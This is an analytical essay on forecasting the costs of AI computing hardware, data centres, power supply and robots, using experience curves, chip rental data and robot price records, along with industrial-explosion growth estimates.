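A rising share need not mean that memory itself became more expensive, because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200 from the generation before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The 63% also covers only the parts of the chip, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out networking, cooling, buildings and the rest of the server.

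Memory could still well be the component that eventually slows the fall in a chip's total cost. If the cost of memory per chip stays constant while the cost of every other component halves, the total falls by only about 18%.

In August 2026 server assemblers told large cloud companies that prices would in many cases rise by more than 15% from early 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, attributes this to memory costs and adds that Amazon's cloud business had already raised its GPU prices by 20%. In November Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year.

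How much memory costs rose depends on what happened to profit margins. At a 75% gross margin, components make up roughly a quarter of a chip's price, and memory about 16%. If chip suppliers passed on only the extra dollars they paid for memory, a 15% price rise would mean that memory costs had almost doubled. If they kept the same percentage margin, a 24% increase in memory costs would explain the same price rise.

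Rents rose much more than server prices. The rent for an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, rose by nearly 60% in a year, according to a newspaper report (星島日報, *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026). On Nvidia's earnings call in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch (王 and 谭, *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026).

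Rental figures are hard to compare because there is no single market. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An analyst who compared one year's transaction prices with the next year's advertised rates would find a 29% increase even if rents had not changed.

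### Negative learning or a shortage?

The evidence mostly suggests that demand for AI hardware has exceeded what a few factories can supply. If so, forecasters should raise their cost forecasts for the next year or two but keep their long-run learning rates unchanged. They should lower those rates if AI hardware is instead repeating the rising costs of nuclear reactors.

Rents for old chips are the clearest sign of a shortage. Companies made and paid for today's H100s years ago, so their production cost cannot have changed. Rents could still rise if replacements became more expensive, but even after a 15% price increase, replacements offer far more computing per dollar than the H100 did. If enough new chips were available, H100 rents should be falling.

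In late 2024 and early 2025 the bottleneck in AI chip production was advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory. Epoch reports that the shortage eased as TSMC expanded, and packaging's share of component costs fell from 19% to 15%. Then memory became scarce, and by May 2026 all three main suppliers were effectively sold out. Epoch expects this shortage to continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which would help if the problem is too few factories, but not much if memory is becoming harder to make. A shortage of purified silicon similarly interrupted the fall in solar module prices.

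Other evidence could still change this assessment, and the best place to look is memory makers' accounts. In a shortage, their prices rise faster than their costs and their margins widen. If rising production costs were pushing up prices, margins would stay flat or shrink. Physical measures would also help, such as how much memory a factory gets from each silicon wafer and how many chips fail inspection. Reactor builders' problems showed up in hours of labour per kilowatt as well as in prices. The most decisive evidence will come after new memory factories open. If the price per gigabyte then stays high even though factories have spare capacity, forecasters should accept that memory has become more expensive to make.

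Tighter credit could also explain higher rents, and some analysts quoted by 星島日報 prefer this explanation. A company that cannot borrow to buy chips has to rent them. This would not be negative learning either, and the effect would end when lending conditions improved rather than when new factories opened.

The shortage may already be easing. In late 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November the B300's rent fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and H100 rents also rose. A few weeks of mixed prices are weak evidence either way. Nvidia is preparing for continued scarcity. It increased its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion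 in one quarter, mostly for memory over several years.

The setback is modest compared with the underlying trend. When price-performance improves by 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress, and a 60% rise in rents cancels about 14 months.

### Buildings

Data-centre buildings are more like reactors than chips are, because local crews assemble them from many suppliers' parts. They are also exposed to the construction industry's generally poor productivity. But they are much simpler and far less regulated, and a change to one hall need not force changes in the next. Developers can also build the same design repeatedly. Builders of a campus planned in Ohio for the AI company OpenAI will get more practice on that one site than most American utilities ever had with one reactor design. The campus will have nine buildings with a total capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts,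 or roughly 470 megawatts each.

A gigawatt-scale data centre can be built in around two years if power is available, compared with ten or more for recent Western reactors. Installation, the last stage, has become faster. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that large cloud companies brought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, into operation in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell had taken. That looks like learning, though the figures come from Nvidia and cover only installation.

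Nvidia also wants its partners to install and test equipment in container-sized modules before they leave the factory. It predicts that this could cut work on site from six months to as little as 14 days. The AP1000's builders had similar hopes for their steel modules and still had years of welding to do. Server modules have better prospects because they are smaller and more alike. But Nvidia's prediction assumes that power, cooling and network connections, which are often the slow part, are already in place.

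No published learning rate covers AI data centres. A cautious forecaster would assume that the cost of the building shell stays roughly constant after inflation and that only factory-made equipment gets cheaper.

### Turbines, transformers and waiting times

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, a one-gigawatt data centre uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and its electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of its total annual cost. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion because it assumes a price of 15 cents and equipment that runs at full power all year.

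Delay is much more expensive. On Epoch's figures, the capital cost of the servers and buildings is about $7.6 billion a year, so leaving them without power for three months once they are in place would waste $1.9 billion, more than three years' electricity bills. Kress told investors that opening a one-gigawatt site a quarter earlier could bring in more than $10 billion of extra revenue. Profit would be smaller, and Nvidia benefits when customers hurry, but even a $1.9 billion loss explains why companies will pay heavily for power that arrives early.

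Power equipment has the longest waits. In 2025 buyers commonly waited two to four years for a large transformer, and turbine makers were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade. American developers were paying more than $2,000 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, about twice the price of a few years earlier. Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, two of the largest turbine makers, have been expanding production.

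Turbines and transformers fall between solar panels and reactors. Factories make them, but in small numbers, and utilities often order transformers to their own specifications. Both are old technologies, so cumulative production doubles slowly and there is little reason to expect rapid learning. Their recent price rises seem to come mainly from a shortage, as with memory chips, but may take longer to reverse because manufacturers who expand for a boom risk being left with idle factories.

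Higher prices for generators, turbines and transformers would raise the cost of AI only modestly. Based on Bernstein's cost breakdown, doubling the cost of all three would raise a data centre's up-front cost by about 11%. A forecaster should therefore treat this equipment mainly as a limit on how much capacity companies can open each year.

### Nuclear deals and solar with batteries

Technology companies have signed several agreements to buy nuclear power, but only those for new reactors will show whether reactors can become cheaper to build. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation, decided to restart. Constellation expected the restart to cost about $1.6 billion, or under $2,000 per kilowatt. The cost is low because an earlier owner paid for construction half a century ago, and few other closed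 reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The same year Google agreed to buy up to 500 megawatts by 2035 from new small reactors designed by the American company Kairos Power.

An AI company could afford expensive nuclear power. Vogtle cost about $15,000 per kilowatt including financing. That comes to about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour if the cost is spread over 40 years at 7% interest, the plant runs 90% of the time, and fuel and staff add three cents. At that price, Epoch's estimate of the annual cost of computing would rise by about 7%. The ten-year wait for a reactor is a bigger obstacle, because the company will have replaced its first servers at least once by the time the reactor opens.

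Solar panels with batteries can be installed sooner and in stages. Suppose a data centre in a sunny place needs a constant gigawatt. Panels there produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the data centre needs at least four gigawatts of panels, or five to allow for losses and some cloudy days. It also needs 16 gigawatt-hours of storage to cover 16 hours without useful sun. At BloombergNEF's 2025 pack price of $108 per kilowatt-hour, the battery packs cost $1.7 billion, and the complete battery installation perhaps twice that. If the solar farm costs $1.00–1.50 per watt, the total is around $8–11 billion, compared with $15 billion for a gigawatt of reactors at Vogtle's cost.

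This comparison favours solar, because the system would still run short of power during a long run of cloudy days. The owner would then need a grid connection or gas generators, or would have to slow the computers down. The panels would also cover at least about 100 square kilometres, which rules out many sites. But the prices of panels and batteries have fallen for decades, and the first part of a solar farm can supply power while crews build the rest. A forecast should allow for further falls in the cost of panels and batteries, with slower falls for land and installation, and should test both flat and rising costs for new reactors.

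### The price of a given capability

Hardware is only one reason AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests. Between April 2024 and late 2025, that cost fell about five- to tenfold a year for the best-value models.

Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that it had used on a test. Comparing only the price per token is a common error, because newer models often cost less per token but generate much longer reasoning, which can make each answer more expensive. They then estimated how price changed over time for models with the same score.

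Part of the fall in price came from competition. To reduce its influence, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so sellers have little room for large profits. After they also removed the effect of better hardware, prices still fell threefold each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. A 49% yearly gain in hardware price-performance explains only about a sixth to a quarter of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale.

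Price declines varied widely around the average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, but in the lowest band it fell only 1.7-fold. When the researchers included models that were not the best value, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two. For programming, they had just 19 models, too few to rule out no progress. Eighteen months is also a very short period from which to project a decade.

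A given level of AI capability has become cheaper, but using the best models has not. In the same data, the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose because developers released larger models that reasoned at greater length. If a task costs $1,000 today and the price of that capability falls fivefold a year, the same quality of work will cost $40 after two years. Hardware improvements alone would lower the cost only to about $450. A customer who always switches to the newest and best model may still pay $1,000.

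Rents for many chips rose between May and late 2026, while the price of tokens fell by almost 60%, according to Kress. In November alone, the average price paid per token fell by 39% and paid use rose by 79%, so total spending grew by 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models, so it does not measure the change in price of a fixed capability. Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased use and therefore demand for chips, which would explain why chip rents rose as token prices fell.

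### Which forecasts need which number

A forecast can go badly wrong by using a reliable number for the wrong purpose.

| What someone wants to forecast | Number to start from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that a fixed budget will buy in 2030 | Chip price-performance, about 49% a year, plus the cost of buildings and power | Growth in production slows, or Nvidia's margin changes |
| A company's computing bill next year | Rental rates and server prices | The shortage ends suddenly |
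| Cost of automating a task that AI can already do | Price of a given capability, falling 5- to 10-fold a year | The fall slows, as it has for the lowest scores |
| Cost of using the best model available | Total cost per task, flat or rising in the test data | Developers choose to make models larger or smaller |
| How much capacity companies can open by a given date | Waiting times for memory, turbines, transformers and grid connections | Manufacturers expand faster or slower than planned |

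Total spending needs a separate forecast, because buyers use more when prices fall. Epoch estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same improvement twice. The price of a given capability already reflects better chips. Someone who assumes that this price falls fivefold a year, and then applies a further 49% yearly gain for hardware, will predict a price that is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and more than seven after five.

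## Forecasting the cost of robots

If robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots, and their number would grow faster as they became cheaper to make. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses experience curves to estimate how fast their number would grow. It is a "rough research note" written for Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

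Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can direct robots as well as people control their own bodies. If technology stayed the same, the number of robots would double at regular intervals. Those intervals would halve if robots became twice as easy to make. How fast growth accelerates therefore depends on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost of a robot, which is another way to express a learning rate.

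They say they have no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they borrow figures from other industries. The table adds the equivalent learning rates.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Production |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Production |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Production |
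| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% | Production |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research spending |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research spending |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | Research spending |

From these figures they guess that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which is equivalent to a learning rate of 13–50%.

The last three rows give rates per doubling of cumulative research spending, whereas ordinary learning rates are per doubling of units made. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robot research will double whenever the robot population does, since more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. But research and production can grow at different speeds. If cost halves after three doublings of research, and research doubles twice as often as the robot population, cost halves after 1.5 doublings of robots. If research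 doubles half as often, it takes six. For chips, the rate is 97% per doubling of research, but about 21–26% per doubling of AI computing capacity.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling of self-replicating robots would take about a year. Their first calculation starts from American factories, which each year produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. That implies a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because AI could run factories better. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to about a year because building new factories that quickly would be very expensive.

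The next table shows how long ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) would take if the first took a year and later ones sped up or slowed down in proportion to cost.

| Learning rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years |
| 21% | 4.4 years |
| 13% | 5.8 years |
| 0% | 10 years |
| −13% | 18 years |

The initial doubling time matters as much as the learning rate. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Starting from that doubling time would make every time in the table six times as long.

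They also extend the curves much further, to the 100 trillion humanoids they think 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings from today, after which the doubling time would be between a few days and less than a second. They treat the shortest times as unrealistic and suggest a limit of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed. Even the long record for lithium-ion batteries covers only about 19 doublings, so no experience curve supports an extrapolation over 30.

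### ARK's forecast for 2025

The figure for robots in the first table comes from ARK Invest, an American investment firm that did not publish its raw data. Its forecast for 2025 can now be checked. ARK's *Industrial Robot Cost Decline* (2017) assumed a learning rate of about 50% and predicted that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025, in 2015 dollars. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected $24,000, because it thought material costs would slow the decline. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017, updated 2019), also from ARK, predicted that annual sales would grow from about 380,000 robots in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025.

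Industrial robots cost about $25,000 each in 2025. The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025) gives average revenue per robot as $31,100 in 2018 and $25,600 in 2024, using figures from the market-research firm Interact Analysis. The firm expected unit sales to grow by 5% in 2025 and revenue by 2.6%, which implies a price of about $25,000. Interact Analysis' *Annual industrial robot shipments ‘will reach more than 760k units in 2030’* (2026) puts unit growth at 5.1% and says average prices are still falling.

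American consumer prices rose by about 36% between 2015 and 2025, so $25,000 is about $18,000 in 2015 dollars, roughly midway between the two forecasts. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values the market at $16.7 billion. If that covers the 542,076 robots installed in 2024, each cost about $30,800, or $23,000 in 2015 dollars, which is closer to BCG's forecast. By these estimates, the real price was about 1.7 to 2.1 times the maximum that ARK predicted.

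ARK's sales forecast was much further off. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was less than a fifth of ARK's figure. ARK had expected lower prices to attract many new buyers, whose orders would reduce prices further. Without those orders, cumulative production doubled fewer times than ARK's price forecast required, so the price would have fallen more slowly than forecast even if the learning rate had been right.

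The actual learning rate is hard to determine. Fewer than 2.5 million robots were working in factories in 2018, and factories installed about 2.9 million more over the next six years, according to the yearly totals in *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). Cumulative production also includes robots already scrapped, so it grew by at most 1.1 doublings. Interact Analysis's average price fell by 18% in that time, or by about 34% after adjusting for American inflation. The learning rate was therefore at least 16% before the inflation adjustment and at least 31% after it.

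Those rates are for prices, and costs may have fallen less. Interact Analysis reported that strong competition had squeezed margins and that many new brands had given up profit to win market share. Exchange rates also matter because Japanese companies earned 47% of the world's robot revenue in 2024. The yen lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between 2018 and 2024, which could explain much of the fall in dollar prices even if Japanese factories had not become more efficient.

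Robot prices also vary widely by region. North American companies ordered 36,766 robots worth $2.25 billion in 2025, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026). That is an average of about $61,000 each, about 3% more than a year earlier. Part of the gap with the world average probably reflects larger or more capable robots, but a forecast for an American factory should still start from American prices.

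### What humanoids cost to buy and to make

Humanoid robots have become cheaper much faster than industrial arms. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold its humanoids for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026).

These averages compare different machines. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all of them the full-size H1. It introduced the medium-sized G1 in 2024, when it sold 410 humanoids, and its range now also includes the compact R1. A buyer of a full-size robot would not necessarily have saved 70%.

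In 2025 Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids and earned 868 million yuan from them, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). That is about 158,000 yuan, or $22,000, per robot. An experience curve from the first five robots to the end of 2025 covers about ten doublings and gives a learning rate of 12%, despite the steep fall in price. But Unitree had already made thousands of four-legged robots, and counting some of that experience would reduce the number of doublings and raise the learning rate. Because the record is short and the models changed so often, neither learning rate is a good basis for a forecast.

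Unitree's accounts also give a rough idea of what its robots cost to make. Its core businesses had a gross margin of about 60% in 2025. If humanoids earned the same margin as its other robots, each cost about 63,000 yuan ($9,000) to produce, excluding research and development. The company-wide margin rose while humanoid prices were falling, so Unitree probably did not lower prices by giving up profit, as some makers of industrial robots did. It also has room to cut prices further if competition increases.

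Much of the cost of a humanoid robot is in its actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints. Hernández Dalas cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that actuators typically account for 40–60% of the total, so halving their cost alone would make a humanoid 20–30% cheaper. Factories can make actuators in large numbers and use similar ones in several joints, which is good reason to expect further savings.

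Unitree's prices are close to the industry average. CGTN (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that companies shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 for $440 million, or about $24,000 each. Individual models cost from around $16,000 to more than $250,000, according to Robotics and Automation News, and most cost $20,000–120,000.

A low price does not mean that a robot can replace a worker. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, but that buyers put only about 10% to practical use. Most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment.

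### The cost of putting a robot to work

Robots are small and made in factories, which favours fast learning. They are more complex than solar panels because their parts depend on each other, so a heavier arm may need stronger motors, a larger battery and new control software. But companies can test changes on a few robots and sell the same model around the world.

Fitting an industrial robot to a workplace requires much more customisation. Specialist firms called system integrators usually choose a gripper, install sensors and safety barriers, connect the robot to other machines and program its movements. A robot that welds car doors and an identical one that packs biscuits need different equipment and programs, so experience from one job only partly applies to the other.

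A rough industry rule of thumb is that a complete system costs about three times as much as the robot alone. The other two-thirds covers engineering as well as grippers, barriers and other equipment, and the usual market statistics do not separate these costs. The share spent on integration is therefore uncertain, and it must vary widely between simple and complicated jobs.

Integration also limits how many robots companies buy. Müller, who directs the International Federation of Robotics' statistics department, calls system integrators "quite often the bottleneck", particularly for small and medium-sized companies that lack their own engineers. This may help explain why robot sales grew much more slowly than ARK expected. Korus had predicted that robots would soon need little or no human programming and could work outside safety cages. The federation says easier programming and integration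 are now reducing deployment costs, but gives no figure.

Slow learning in integration can hold back the whole system. Suppose an installed robot costs 100, of which half is hardware with a learning rate of 20% and half is integration with a rate of 2%. After five doublings,

cost = 50 × 0.8⁵ + 50 × 0.98⁵ = 16.4 + 45.2 = about 62

| Doublings | Hardware | Integration | Total | Integration's share |
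|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 | 49 | 89 | 55% |
| 3 | 26 | 47 | 73 | 65% |
| 5 | 16 | 45 | 62 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 41 | 46 | 88% |

A forecaster who applied the hardware's learning rate to the whole system would predict a cost of 33 after five doublings, about half the correct figure. Averaging the two rates gives a learning rate of 11% and a cost of 56, which is also too low.

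Cumulative production of industrial robots would take a long time to double five times. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, even the first doubling would take more than six years. Cumulative production of humanoids could double five times much sooner, because 32 times the present total is only about 700,000 robots.

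Humanoids might also need less integration, because they could use tools and workspaces designed for people. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid for this reason, and more specialised machines to replace them later. Humanoids would reduce customisation only if the same robot could learn many jobs without much help from engineers.

### Letting AI do the engineering

AI could do much of the integration itself. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robot hardware has been good enough for decades. Industrial arms were already stronger and more precise than human arms, but people had to program every movement in advance because the machines could not see or think. Binder expects AI that can do any remote job to be able to control robots too.

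In the example above, suppose half of the integration cost is for programming and engineering, and AI makes that work almost free. The system's cost after five doublings would then be about 39 instead of 62. Grippers, barriers and installation would account for most of the remaining cost. At a 2% learning rate, experience alone would never save that much in practice.

Most of this saving would happen only once, as when Chinese utilities replaced imported reactor parts. An analyst who fitted an experience curve to the years when AI took over the engineering would find very fast learning and might wrongly expect it to continue. AI could also keep lowering costs by doing research, which produced more than half of the savings in solar modules and batteries. Costs could then fall quickly even if production grew slowly, and curves based on past production would overestimate future costs.

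AI labour would remove some causes of high or rising costs more easily than others.

| Cause | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or faulty drawings | Complete and check the design before work starts | Faults that appear only in operation |
| Engineering, supervision and records | Do most of the work cheaply | Decisions that the law reserves for people |
| Idle crews and missing tools | Plan the work better and direct robots on site | Late deliveries, bad weather, time for concrete to set |
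| Experience lost during a pause | Preserve knowledge and train new crews | Closed factories and missing suppliers |
| Customisation | Adapt each design at little cost | Parts that factories make in small numbers |
| New safety requirements | Redesign and document the plant faster | Extra steel, concrete and equipment |
| Weak demand | Lower the price | Too few orders to learn from |

AI would have helped reactor builders greatly, because engineering, supervision and other indirect costs caused most of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. AI could do much of the engineering and supervision, and better planning could prevent some of the rework that added to it. But a country that wanted thicker containment walls would still have to pay for the extra steel they require.

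AI would also have to wait for evidence from real plants, such as the slow damage to the solvent at Boundary Dam. Better simulations might have helped engineers predict that damage sooner, but only if someone already understood the chemistry well enough.

Binder's argument for rapid growth does not depend on experience curves. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. He finds that physical output would double about every year with 2017 production methods, and in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Robots and computer chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow growth.

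If Binder is right, robots could multiply quickly without becoming cheaper. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If installation tripled the cost, payback would still take only about 18 weeks. Once a robot can do a person's whole job, it matters much less that integration costs fall slowly, but few humanoids do useful work today.

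The calculation assumes that factories, mines and power plants will not become much more expensive to build. Binder thinks mining, at about 1% of output, is too small a part of the economy for higher mining costs to matter much. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. He also expects prices to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. He thinks regulation would slow the expansion, but that stopping it everywhere would be hard because countries that allowed it would gain so much. Reactor costs in China have stayed level, which suggests that some countries can keep building large projects without costs rising, but a reactor still takes years to build there.

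Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a similar weakness in their own estimate, because factories, machines or infrastructure with a less favourable experience curve could slow the growth in robots. Suppose the first doubling of the robot population takes 12 months, with half of its cost going to robots and other machines with a learning rate of 20%, and the other half to buildings, mines and power plants. After ten doublings, the next would take about 1.3 months if all costs fell at the machines' rate, 6.6 months if the cost of buildings, mines and power plants stayed the same, and 21 months if it rose by 13% per doubling, as in the French reactor programme. The robots themselves would be almost 90% cheaper in all three cases.
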